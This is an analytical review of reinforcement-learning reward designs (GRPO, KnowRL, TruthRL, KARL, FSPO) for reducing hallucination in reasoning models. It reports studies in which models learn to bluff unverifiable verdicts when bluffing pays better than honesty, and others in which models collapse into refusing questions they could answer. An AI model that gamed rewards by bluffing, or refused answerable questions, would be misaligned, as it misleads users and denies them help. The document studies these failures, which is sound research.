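Li and Ng's theorem on noise concerns the gradient, which is the direction in which an update moves the model's parameters. They estimate it by multiplying the reward by the direction that would make the sampled output more likely. If p is now the probability of a right answer, this estimate is zero with probability 1 − p. If all right outputs share the same direction, with length 1, the estimate's mean has length p and its variance is p(1 − p). This variance is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as p falls, although Li and Ng call it "extremely high" when p is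 small. In their proof, they say more accurately that the variance is high relative to the mean. The variance divided by the squared mean is (1 − p)/p, which grows as p falls.

| Probability of a right answer, p | Variance, p(1 − p) | Variance ÷ squared mean | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99 | 9.9 |

If the model gets a question right once in a hundred attempts, the standard deviation of the estimate is about ten times its mean. The model usually learns nothing from such a question and occasionally gets a large update.

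That large push could help explain false steps, although the theorem doesn't establish this. If only one rollout in a GRPO group of eight is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Rare successes therefore get the largest advantages, and Ding and colleagues found that they are also the most likely to contain flawed reasoning. A lucky guess on a hard question would strongly reinforce any false claims that came before it.

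The exploration theorem is the weakest of the three. Li and Ng argue that a model must keep sampling widely to find right answers, so maximizing the reward forces its entropy (the spread of its output probabilities) to stay above some minimum, and that wide sampling produces more hallucinations. A model may well need to explore while it learns, but maximizing the reward doesn't require it, because a model that always gives the same right answer has zero entropy and the highest possible reward. Li and Ng's own theorem on confident wrong answers describes a model with zero entropy that training can't change, which would be impossible if training enforced a minimum. High entropy doesn't have to produce false statements either, since a model can vary its wording or the order of its steps while everything it writes is true.

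The theorem on confident wrong answers is mathematically correct. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 1, every sample earns zero reward, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't move the model toward a better answer. Li and Ng call this a "spurious local optimum", though they note in their proof that it is, strictly speaking, a minimum on a broad plateau. Language models rarely give an answer with a probability of exactly 1, so in practice the problem arises when the right answer is so unlikely that sampling almost never produces it.

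None of the theorems has a term for whether a step is true. They concern how often the final answer is right and what happens when it is usually wrong, so they can't by themselves explain why a false step survives when the final answer is right. A zero gradient also leaves the model unchanged, so it can explain why training fails to correct an existing error, but not why a model would hallucinate more after training than before.

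### Groups that give no signal

GRPO plateaus whenever every rollout in a group is wrong, because every advantage is then zero. If each rollout has a 1% chance of being correct, all the rollouts in a group of 16 will be wrong about 85% of the time.

In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with 16 rollouts per question. All 16 rollouts were wrong in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end. If rollouts C and D were in such a group, C's true statements would get no credit and D's false ones would get no penalty.

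*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives an exact formula for what a mixed group contributes. If k of G rollouts are right, the update (leaving out clipping and the penalty for drift) is

√(k(G − k)) / G × (average direction of right rollouts − average direction of wrong rollouts).

With eight rollouts, the first factor is 0 when none or all are right, 0.33 when one is right, and 0.5 when four are right. The bracket shows that GRPO moves the model toward whatever distinguishes the right rollouts from the wrong ones. A false claim that is equally common in both has no consistent effect on the update, and a false claim found only in right rollouts, like the one about Kraków, becomes more likely.

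Once every rollout answers "Warsaw", the question provides no training signal, even if half the traces still contain the false claim that Curie was born in Kraków. Training on a question can therefore stop before the traces are accurate.

Researchers have found ways to learn from all-wrong groups, but these methods also check only the answer. Feng and colleagues vary the penalty for wrong outputs according to the model's confidence in them, and report better results than GRPO on a mathematics benchmark, mainly on the hardest problems. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) drops the group average and gives every right rollout +1 and every wrong one −1. This restores the signal in all-wrong groups, but in an all-right group the Kraków claim would get +1 instead of 0.

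### Does the answer depend on the trace?

Outcome rewards can correct a reasoning trace only if its content affects the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test whether the trace affects the answer.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is a test of trace faithfulness. The researchers cut the trace off after each token and make the model answer at once. They then compare the probability of its original answer at that point with the probability after the full trace:

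CIR = (1/T) × the sum over k of JS(pₖ, p_T).

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A CIR near zero means the answer was already about as likely near the start of the trace as at the end.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could recover the answer from the trace. After the answer is deleted from the trace, another model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to work it out, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of traces for which the two results match. If GPT-4o-mini needs the question, the trace is missing something.

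Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 40 tasks, including logic puzzles, matrix manipulation and geometry, rewarding only the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt, as its trace.

A control experiment suggests the model often didn't need the trace. Yu and colleagues trained the same model on the same tasks without letting it reason. On the tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, it did about as well as the model that wrote traces, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, the model that wrote traces was 18 points more accurate.

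The mechanism of Wen and colleagues can work well when the answer depends on the trace, but otherwise α and β are nearly equal and it has little effect. CIR and SR both rose reliably on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of a standard mathematics benchmark, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The answer's dependence on the trace would also explain why Wen and colleagues, who worked on hard mathematics, saw reasoning improve.

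Neither CIR nor SR tests whether the steps are true, so a clear, influential trace can still rest on a false fact. CIR is an average over the whole trace, so a model that settles the answer in the first few lines and spends the rest checking it will score low even if those lines were essential. SR does not appear to depend much on the choice of verifier, since a second model gave nearly the same scores. The models tested were small, had no earlier training in long reasoning, and could write at most 1,024 tokens of it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SR generally improved with training, though CIR stayed near zero on some tasks.

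Even the 3B model could score higher with different training. For eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 64 worked traces from o3-mini, with the final answers left out. After the same answer-only training as before, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both, with similar accuracy.

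### When does checking answers teach a model to bluff?

Group-based training favours whichever behaviour earns more reward on average, and the comparison between α and β is a special case of this rule. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses the rule to predict when a model will learn to make claims that nobody can check.

In one task, the model judges whether a short computer program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm by running the program. It can also answer "correct", which tests can never fully confirm. The model earns a fixed reward b for "correct", whether or not that is true, and a reward r for "buggy" with a valid failing input. On a buggy program, it always earns b by falsely answering "correct", while an honest attempt earns r only if the input makes the program fail, which happens with probability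 p.

If k of n rollouts on a buggy program bluff, their expected advantage is ((n − k)/n)(b − pr), and that of the honest attempts is (k/n)(pr − b). Honesty should therefore survive if pr/b is greater than 1. Researchers can measure p before reinforcement learning begins, so this is a prediction about how a run will end. (Bottman and Oblomkov subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does both, which moves the threshold.)

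The prediction was tested in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, two code models and school mathematics with an "I don't know" option. In the logic puzzles, the model decides whether a statement follows from given rules, and the unchecked claim is that it does. For one model, p started at 0.77 and b was 0.6. When r was 0.621, pr/b was 0.80, and after 100 training steps the model gave the honest verdict on none of the test puzzles where the statement didn't follow. When r was 0.831, pr/b was 1.07, and the model gave the honest verdict on 94% of those puzzles in one run and 96% in another.

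No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as honesty of 20% or less. The threshold is only loosely established for code, because the nearest clear outcomes were collapse at 0.95 and survival at 2.0, and each model had one run at each value.

Some runs with pr/b below 1 also survived, because p can rise during training. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's initial success rate. At pr/b = 0.95, all four runs with the real checker recovered to 68–85% honesty, while all four lottery runs collapsed. The outcome depends on whether the checker improves the remaining honest attempts faster than bluffs replace them.

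The full condition is p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where p̃ is the success rate weighted toward questions on which the model still gives both verdicts. The term κ reflects questions on which the unchecked verdict is true. Learning to say "correct" about correct programs also makes the model more likely to say it about buggy ones. This effect is strongest early in training, and at pr/b = 1.25 it reduced honesty to 0% and 7% in the two code models before they began to recover. A very high r instead makes the models less likely to call correct programs correct. At pr/b = 3, the code models did so for only 45% and 52% of correct programs, compared with 80% and 74% before training.

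These experiments used models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and the bluff was a final verdict that the researchers had chosen to reward. They didn't score claims inside a trace. If the rule also holds for such claims, an answer-only reward does little to train a model to get incidental facts right, because a statement's accuracy affects the reward only when it changes the answer.

The collapsed models retained at least some of the relevant knowledge. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds of logic puzzle apart. In ten models that later collapsed, the same probe, given one puzzle of each kind, still ranked them correctly 92 to 99% of the time. But its scores had shifted, so with the original cutoff it classed between 55% and 98% of the puzzles where the statement didn't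 follow as ones where it did.

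## What happens when the whole reasoning trace gets one factuality score?

A fact-checker that reads the trace can tell rollout A from rollout B, which an answer checker can't do. KnowRL (Ren et al.) checks the facts in each trace and adds one factuality score to the reward. In the Curie example, this lowers A's advantage but leaves it positive, so training still reinforces the false claim about Kraków. In the experiments, KnowRL cut wrong answers substantially, but the model did so by refusing more questions, not by getting more right. Most of that change occurred even without the factuality score.

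### Splitting a text into facts

Min and colleagues introduced this kind of scoring in *FActScore* (2023), as a way to grade long texts that mix true and false statements. A sentence such as "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" makes more than one claim, so a single verdict on the sentence would be too coarse. FActScore splits the text into atomic facts, checks each against a chosen source, and takes the share that the source supports:

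f(y) = supported atomic facts in y / all atomic facts in y.

A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it responds to. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the formula: there is no reasonable dispute about whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap.

Weighting every claim equally can understate an error that the rest of a reasoning trace depends on. Rollout A's whole argument depends on Curie's birthplace, which it gets wrong, but the birthplace is only one of three claims, so the trace scores 0.67. If it also mentioned five true but irrelevant facts, such as that Curie was a physicist, its score would rise to 0.88 without the mistake being fixed.

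The formula also doesn't account for what a text leaves out. *FActScore* warns that a model can raise its score by refusing too often or by stating fewer facts. Someone reading an evaluation can allow for this by checking response length, but during training the model gets a higher reward for the shorter, safer text, and the update makes such text more likely.

### How KnowRL computes the reward

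Ren and colleagues first built a set of training questions with evidence attached. They took questions from three public datasets and discarded those that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly at the first attempt. They used GPT-4o to remove vague questions and identify the entities in the rest, such as people and films. The researchers kept only questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly at the first attempt in 300 to 700 tokens. They linked each entity to at most three Wikipedia entries whose titles matched or contained it, and dropped questions without a match, which left 3,177.

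The model then went through a "cold start", in which it imitated R1's traces on another 1,798 questions. After that came 150 steps of GRPO. KnowRL scores each rollout as follows:

1. The format term is +1 if the reasoning and the answer are in the right tags, and −1 if not.
2. A judge model reads the final answer. The answer term is +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.
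3. A language model splits the trace into atomic facts.
4. For each fact, the system retrieves passages from the question's Wikipedia text, and a verifier marks the fact 1 if they support it and 0 if they don't.
5. The factual term is the average of these marks, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The reward is the sum of the three terms. This design is from the version of the paper published at the ACL conference in 2026. The first version, from June 2025, gave 1/15 of a point for each supported fact, up to 15 facts, and added these points only if the final answer was wrong. Under that formula, a false claim did not lower the reward for a trace that reached the right answer, and A and B would have received the same reward. A trace with 15 supported facts and 15 false ones would also have earned the full point. The formula had no separate reward for a refusal.

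### The Curie question again

Suppose that all four Curie rollouts follow the format and that the verifier judges every claim correctly.

| Rollout | Format | Answer | Supported share | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage with answer-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false claim, right answer) | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 3.67 | +0.88 | +1 |
| B (no false claim, right answer) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | +1.10 | +1 |
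| C (no false claim, wrong answer) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.88 | −1 |
| D (false claim, wrong answer) | 1 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1.10 | −1 |

The factual term moves every advantage slightly in the right direction. The advantage for "Curie was born in Kraków" falls from +1 to +0.88, and C's three true statements still get −0.88.

The reason is that the answer term can change the reward by 3, while the factual term can change it by at most 1. A wrong answer with a perfect trace earns 1, so it always scores below a right answer, which earns 3 even with no supported facts.

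The factual term has much more influence when every rollout gives the same answer. In a group with two rollouts like A and two like B, an answer-only reward would give all four an advantage of zero, but KnowRL's rewards are 3.67, 3.67, 4 and 4. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small here, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, and training discourages the Kraków trace as strongly as it would discourage a wrong answer. In a group of wrong answers, C would likewise get a positive advantage and D a negative one.

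A single wrong answer can undo this. In a group of eight with one rollout like A, six like B and one like D, the wrong answer lowers the mean enough to give A an advantage of +0.11. Whether the same false claim is rewarded or penalized therefore depends on the other rollouts' answers. When A's advantage is negative, it also penalizes the true statement that Poland's capital is Warsaw, a problem that only credit for individual sentences can address.

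### Fewer wrong answers, but no more right ones

Ren and colleagues tested KnowRL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 300 SimpleQA questions. They report the rates of wrong answers and refusals, and the remaining answers are correct.

| | Wrong | Refused | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.00% (234) | 20.33% (61) | 1.67% (5) |
| After KnowRL | 57.67% (173) | 40.67% (122) | 1.67% (5) |

Wrong answers fell by 61 and refusals rose by 61. This helps anyone who would have believed one of those 61 answers, but it isn't evidence that the model recalls more facts.

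Ren and colleagues say that KnowRL helps a model recognize the boundary of its knowledge, but SimpleQA is too hard for this model to test that claim. Before training, the model attempted 239 questions and got 5 right. Refusing 61 of those attempts at random would have lost it only about 1.3 right answers on average. The results would therefore look nearly the same whether the model had learned where its knowledge ends or had merely become readier to refuse. The rate of false refusals, meaning refusals of questions the model could have answered, would distinguish the two, but Ren and colleagues did not measure it.

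The first version of the paper reported SimpleQA as a single accuracy figure, which rose from 1.92% to 4.56%. That figure leaves refusals out of the denominator, so it can rise even if the model gives no more right answers. In the table above, five right answers are 2.1% of attempts before training and 2.8% after. A second model, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, fell from 5.19% to 4.58% on the same measure but improved from 13.27% to 16.23% on ChineseSimpleQA, a Chinese counterpart of the benchmark.

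### Which part of the reward did the work?

Ren and colleagues also trained the distilled model with parts of the reward removed. It gave wrong answers to 60.67% of the SimpleQA questions when trained with only the format and answer terms, and to 57.67% when the factual term was included. The factual term therefore accounts for 3 of the 20.33 points by which wrong answers fell. Those 3 points are nine questions out of 300, a difference that could easily come from which questions were in the sample.

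When the reward had format and factual terms but no answer term, wrong answers rose from 74.00% to 80.67%. On ChineseSimpleQA, the model gave 58.33% wrong answers with the factual term in the combined reward and 41.00% without it, although it also refused more often without it.

One possible explanation for both results is that a trace ending in "I don't know" contains few claims that Wikipedia can support, while a trace that works toward an answer usually contains some. If so, the factual term rewards the model for continuing to make claims, which leads to wrong answers on questions it can't answer, whereas the answer term rewards it for refusing. Nobody has tested this directly by comparing the factual scores of refusing and answering traces.

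In the first version's ablation, by contrast, the format and factual terms without the answer term gave the best SimpleQA accuracy of any combination, 6.16% compared with 4.56% for the full reward. That version used a different reward formula and a measure that excluded refusals, so the two ablations don't strictly contradict each other. But the factual term looks best under one formula and measure and worst under the other, so its effect is not yet well established.

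Ren and colleagues view the factual reward more favourably. They credit it with making the model's thinking more reliable, and they report that the facts in its traces became more accurate during training. This evidence deserves some weight because it concerns the traces themselves. The reward may have improved the traces while barely changing the answers, which is quite plausible given the earlier finding that answers often don't depend on the trace.

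A rising share of supported facts is still hard to interpret because the reward is based directly on that share. The model might be stating fewer false facts, or it might be dropping risky claims and adding safe ones. Counting the claims in each trace would help distinguish these explanations, as would scoring the traces with a verifier that was not used in training.

The cold start also contributed a good deal. In the first version's results, the untrained model scored 33.05 on TruthfulQA. After the cold start, it scored 36.84 with training on the format term alone and 38.19 with the full reward, so most of the gain came without rewarding facts or answers. Without the cold start, the full reward raised the score only to 33.54.

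### An attempt to reproduce the result

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to independently reproduce KnowRL and four other methods. They started with the model that Ren and colleagues had released. Its SimpleQA accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, a somewhat larger increase than in the original paper. But the model refused most of the questions, and Amatya and colleagues attribute the increase to the fact that the measure excludes refusals.

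When they trained the model themselves with a cold start and 150 steps of GRPO, the refusal rate in the last fifth of training was only 0.2%, but the reward settled well below the published level. Every run that used the released code's learning rate or skipped the cold start collapsed into refusals. The method is difficult to judge from a single result because changing one training setting can take it from almost never refusing to collapsing into refusals.

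To compare the five methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues also trained them all on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. KnowRL made almost no difference to the model's short answers. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, right answers fell from 3.4% to 3.2% and refusals rose from 81.2% to 82.2%. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 40.3%. Neither change in accuracy was statistically significant. Long answers got worse. In biographies, the average number of claims rose from 27.6 to 29.8, and the share that web searches supported fell from 35.1% to 28.1%.

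This comparison is in some ways harsh on KnowRL. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is not a slow-thinking model, and it already refused four-fifths of the SimpleQA questions, which left little to gain from more refusals. KnowRL was designed for short questions, so the biographies lie outside its training. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, with a smaller budget than the original papers, and they scored responses, not traces. Their results remove the main independent support KnowRL might have had, but they don't show that a factual reward can't work.

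### When does a guess pay?

The refusals follow from the answer term, and a short calculation shows how. Let p be the model's chance of being right if it attempts a question. Under KnowRL, an attempt earns an average of

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

and a refusal earns 1. An attempt pays better only if 3p − 1 is greater than 1, which means p must be above 2/3.

Suppose the Curie group had a fifth rollout that states only supported facts and ends in "I don't know". Its reward is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and its advantage in the group of five is +0.39. Training therefore makes a refusal more likely, even though two of the other four attempts are right.

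The threshold of 2/3 assumes that the trace earns the same factual score whether the model guesses or refuses. If a guessing trace has a supported share of s and a refusing trace a share of t, the threshold becomes (2 + t − s)/3. When the guess requires invented facts, s is low and the threshold rises. With s = 0.5 and t = 1, the model should be 83% sure before it answers. The threshold falls when the refusing trace contains nothing the verifier can support. With s = 0.6 and t = 0, it is 47%. The factual term can therefore discourage or encourage guessing, depending on what the model writes before it refuses.

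On SimpleQA, the distilled model is correct in about 2% of its attempts. KnowRL's reward would be highest if the model refused nearly every question, yet after training it still attempted 59% of them. The collapse that Amatya and colleagues observed is close to the behavior that would maximize the reward on questions this hard.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, and does not score the trace. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt scores 2p − 1 on average, so guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing when p is above 1/2. If a refusal also scores −1, guessing has the higher expected reward whenever there is any chance of being right.

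| Right | Refusal | Wrong | Guessing pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 (KnowRL) | −1 | 2/3 |
| +1 | +0.5 | −1 | 3/4 |
| +1 | 0 (TruthRL) | −1 | 1/2 |
| +1 | −0.5 | −1 | 1/4 |
| +1 or +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Ren and colleagues tested the last case by training KnowRL with a refusal reward of −1. As predicted, the model guessed where it had previously refused. TruthRL also confirms the prediction. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with retrieved documents to read. Before training, the model refused 7.7% of the test questions. After training with a reward of −1 for both refusals and wrong answers, it refused 0.2%. Right answers rose from 48.8% to 60.3%, the highest of any method they tried, but wrong answers fell only slightly, from 43.5% to 39.5%. With a refusal reward of 0, the model gave 56.6% right answers and 19.4% wrong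 ones.

They also trained versions with refusal rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, which allows a rough check of the other thresholds.

| Refusal reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the refusal reward from 0 to +0.5 should make the model refuse questions it has a 50 to 75% chance of answering correctly. Refusals rose by 9.7 points and right answers fell by 6.1, so about 63% of the answers it gave up would have been right, which is within the predicted range. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 added 8.6 points of refusals, and about 13% of those answers would have been right, below the predicted 25 to 50%. These are differences between separately trained models, so an exact match would be surprising, but they still show that the answers lost to refusals went from mostly wrong to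 mostly right as the reward increased.

TruthRL also provides evidence about knowledge boundaries, which KnowRL does not. Its trained model refused far more often when refusing was useful. It refused 84.5% of a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, compared with 24.0% of all questions.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding the quality of the whole reasoning trace with a single score. They multiplied the answer reward by this score, added the two, or applied the score only to right answers. None of the three methods changed the rate of wrong answers by more than 0.3 points, and all slightly lowered the truthfulness score (right answers minus wrong ones). Adding the two gave the best reasoning score, 59.1%, compared with 56.6% for the answer reward alone and 50.2% before training.

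They conclude that rewarding answers alone implicitly improves reasoning. But judging by their results, most of the increase in the reasoning score seems to have come from a change in the mix of right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Before training, reasoning scored 92% on average when the answer was right, 12.1% when it was wrong and 0% when the model refused. If those averages had stayed the same, the new mix alone would have raised the overall score from 50.2% to about 54.4%. Only the remaining 2 points or so could come from better reasoning behind the same kind of answer.

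### Why refusals can take over

The thresholds compare average rewards, but GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can reinforce refusal much more strongly than the reward designer intended. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are wrong and one is a refusal. The refusal gets an advantage of +2.65 for any reward above that of a wrong answer, whether it is +1, 0 or −0.9, because the division removes the size of the gap.

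Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained models with TruthRL's reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. Early in training, most groups that mixed refusals with other outcomes contained only refusals and wrong answers, so refusing nearly always got the higher reward. The model then began refusing questions it could have answered. With the smallest of three batch sizes, it soon refused everything. A group made up entirely of refusals gives no training signal, so further training can't bring the answers back. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

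KnowRL's training questions seem likely to produce the same conditions, because Ren and colleagues removed those that a 7-billion-parameter model could answer on its first attempt. The trap might explain the collapsed runs in the reproduction, although Amatya and colleagues did not analyse their groups this way.

KARL makes the reward for a refusal depend on the other rollouts in the group. If at least one rollout is right, KARL presumes the model can answer, and refusals and wrong answers both score −1. If none is right, a refusal scores +1 and a wrong answer −1. A right answer always scores +1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use this rule and the other half use an answer-only reward. The answer-only reward gives no signal in groups with no right answer, which keeps the model from learning to refuse too often. In the second stage, all the questions use the new rule.

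The mix of rewards in the first stage matters. When Gao and colleagues used the answer-only reward alone in that stage, the model stopped refusing altogether, and the second stage could not restore refusals because there were none left to reward. When they left that reward out entirely, correct answers on NaturalQuestions fell to 36.0%.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions show what each reward trades away.

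| Training | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Answer-only reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL answers more questions than TruthRL, but it is also wrong more often. Its reward rule favors guessing at a lower chance of being correct. In a group of eight where the other seven rollouts all attempt the question, a refusal scores +1 only if all seven are wrong. If each attempt is correct with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)⁷. Before GRPO's rescaling, an attempt has a higher expected reward than a refusal when p is greater than (1 − p)⁷, or above about 20%. This threshold rises as more of the other rollouts refuse.

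Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Gao and colleagues trained two models, tested each on four question sets, and ranked the methods by a reliability score that penalizes frequent refusal. KARL comes first in seven of the eight cases. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of multiple-choice questions, where TruthRL's reward scores 91.1 and KARL scores 89.4. TruthRL's own measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and by that measure KARL also beats TruthRL's reward in seven of the eight cases. The exception this time is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, where the model gets 26.3% of answers right and 24.2% wrong with KARL, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% with TruthRL's reward.

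## Can true and false steps in the same trace be rewarded differently?

True and false steps in the same trace can be rewarded differently if the training algorithm gives each sentence its own advantage, which KnowRL does not do. Three later methods use a verifier to set the credit for each sentence. They all stop rewarding rollout A's false sentence about Kraków, but they differ in how they treat a true sentence in a trace that ends in a wrong answer. All three reportedly outperform answer-only training, though the part of the gain from scoring sentences is often small or hard to isolate.

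### How FSPO sets the credit for a sentence

Li and Ng presented Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It needs training questions that come with evidence, such as Wikipedia passages. FSPO splits the trace into sentences, and a verifier gives each one a label:

- +1 if the evidence entails the sentence,
- 0 if the sentence is neutral, which includes remarks such as "Wait",
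- −1 if the evidence contradicts the sentence.

The reward for a rollout is the answer score, 1 or 0, plus the average label:

R = answer score + (sum of labels / number of sentences).

GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage, A, for each rollout. FSPO then flips the sign of A where needed so that it is positive for every entailed sentence and negative for every contradicted one. Neutral sentences keep the original A. Li and Ng argue that training should encourage accurate reasoning and discourage inaccurate reasoning whether or not the final answer is right.

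FSPO gives facts more weight than KnowRL does, since in KnowRL a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one. The labels can change FSPO's reward by 2, but the answer can change it by only 1. For example, a wrong answer after a fully supported trace gets a reward of 1, while a right answer after two contradicted sentences and one supported sentence gets 0.67.

The table applies FSPO to the Curie example, assuming that the evidence covers every claim and the verifier makes no mistakes.

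| Rollout | Answer score | Average label | Reward | Advantage before flipping | False sentence | True sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Kraków, right answer) | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | +0.28 | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| B (all true, right answer) | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.39 | – | +1.39 |
| C (all true, wrong answer) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.28 | – | +0.28 |
| D (Paris, wrong answer) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1.39 | −1.39 | +1.39 |

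Every false sentence now has a negative advantage and every true sentence a positive one, which neither an answer-only reward nor KnowRL achieved.

### What the flip rewards

The sizes of these advantages make less sense than their signs. The label determines only the sign, while the size depends on how far the rollout's reward is from the group average. "Paris is in France" gets +1.39, as much as anything in B and five times as much as A's useful sentence about Poland's capital. The sentence is true, but it appears only because the model got Curie's birthplace wrong, and it leads to a wrong answer. The further a rollout falls below the average, the more credit its true sentences receive. The claims about Kraków and Paris are equally false, but the Kraków claim gets only a fifth of the penalty because A's reward is close to the average.

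Rewarding "Paris is in France" does little immediate harm. An update changes the probability of a sentence given the text before it, so the model becomes more likely to write this sentence after claiming that Curie was born in Paris. The penalty on that false claim makes the model less likely to reach that point. The greater risk is that the model learns to state safe facts in general, because FSPO rewards them whether or not they help answer the question.

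In rollout C, the true sentences about the Russian Empire get +0.28 each, but they lead directly to "St Petersburg", which is wrong according to the answer key. If the answer keeps its original −0.28, training encourages the argument while discouraging its conclusion.

FSPO's formula can produce a zero update even when a trace contains entailed or contradicted sentences. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the advantage is zero, and flipping its sign has no effect. Eight rollouts like A would each earn 1.33, and the false claim they share would go uncorrected. Li and Ng say that a single entailed or contradicted sentence guarantees a non-zero update, which would let the model escape the confident wrong answers in their theorem, but FSPO can learn from a group of wrong answers only if some traces have a better average label than others.

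Li and Ng also don't explain how they turned their verifier's score into three labels. The verifier, Vectara's hallucination detector HHEM-2.1, produces a single score for how well a text supports a claim. A low score could mean that the evidence contradicts a sentence or only that it doesn't mention the subject. If low scores became −1, FSPO would penalize "Poland's capital is Warsaw" whenever the evidence covered only Curie's childhood, and it might penalize "Wait" as well. If low scores became 0, no sentence would ever count as contradicted. Two cutoffs would produce three labels, but they still wouldn't distinguish sentences the evidence contradicts from those it doesn't address.

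### Is FSPO better than ordinary training on the same questions?

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions that require combining several facts and about 8,500 mathematics problems, using ordinary answer-only GRPO for the mathematics. For the factual questions, only the verifier was given the Wikipedia passages, so the models had to recall the facts. Scores on the three hallucination benchmarks rose sharply.

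| Model, before → after FSPO | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

These figures reflect both the factuality reward and the effect of training in general. Two of the models started well below chance on the two-answer HaluEval-QA task, so part of their improvement may come from learning to give a usable answer. The choice of training questions also matters, since the answer-only baseline in *FARCA* improved on TruthfulQA too after training on a similar mixture.

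The fair comparison is therefore with GRPO trained on the same data. Li and Ng made this comparison for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and also tested a version that added the average label to the reward but did not flip any signs. FSPO scored higher than both on HaluEval-QA throughout training. They plot these results as curves without stating the baselines' scores, and they don't show the comparison for TruthfulQA or HalluQA. The results support the claim that flipping signs helps, but they don't show how many of the 35 points gained on HaluEval-QA came from the factuality reward.

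FSPO's traces also had higher factuality scores than GRPO's at a similar length. The similar length suggests that the model was not padding its traces with extra facts, although FSPO trains the model to raise this score. HaluEval-QA accuracy improved as the number of fact-checked questions rose to 2,000, but the results with 4,000 and 8,000 were mediocre. That is hard to explain if the labels steadily teach the model to be more accurate.

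Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. On TruthfulQA, FSPO raised the model's score from 34.6 to 37.1, while GRPO lowered it to 33.3. On HaluEval-QA, GRPO raised the score from 45.9 to 50.9, and FSPO raised it to 48.9. This was not an exact replication, because the researchers used a much smaller model and added the evidence to FSPO's training prompts. They were also testing FSPO as a competitor to their own method, FaithRL.

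### Gui and colleagues: credit for the steps the answer needs

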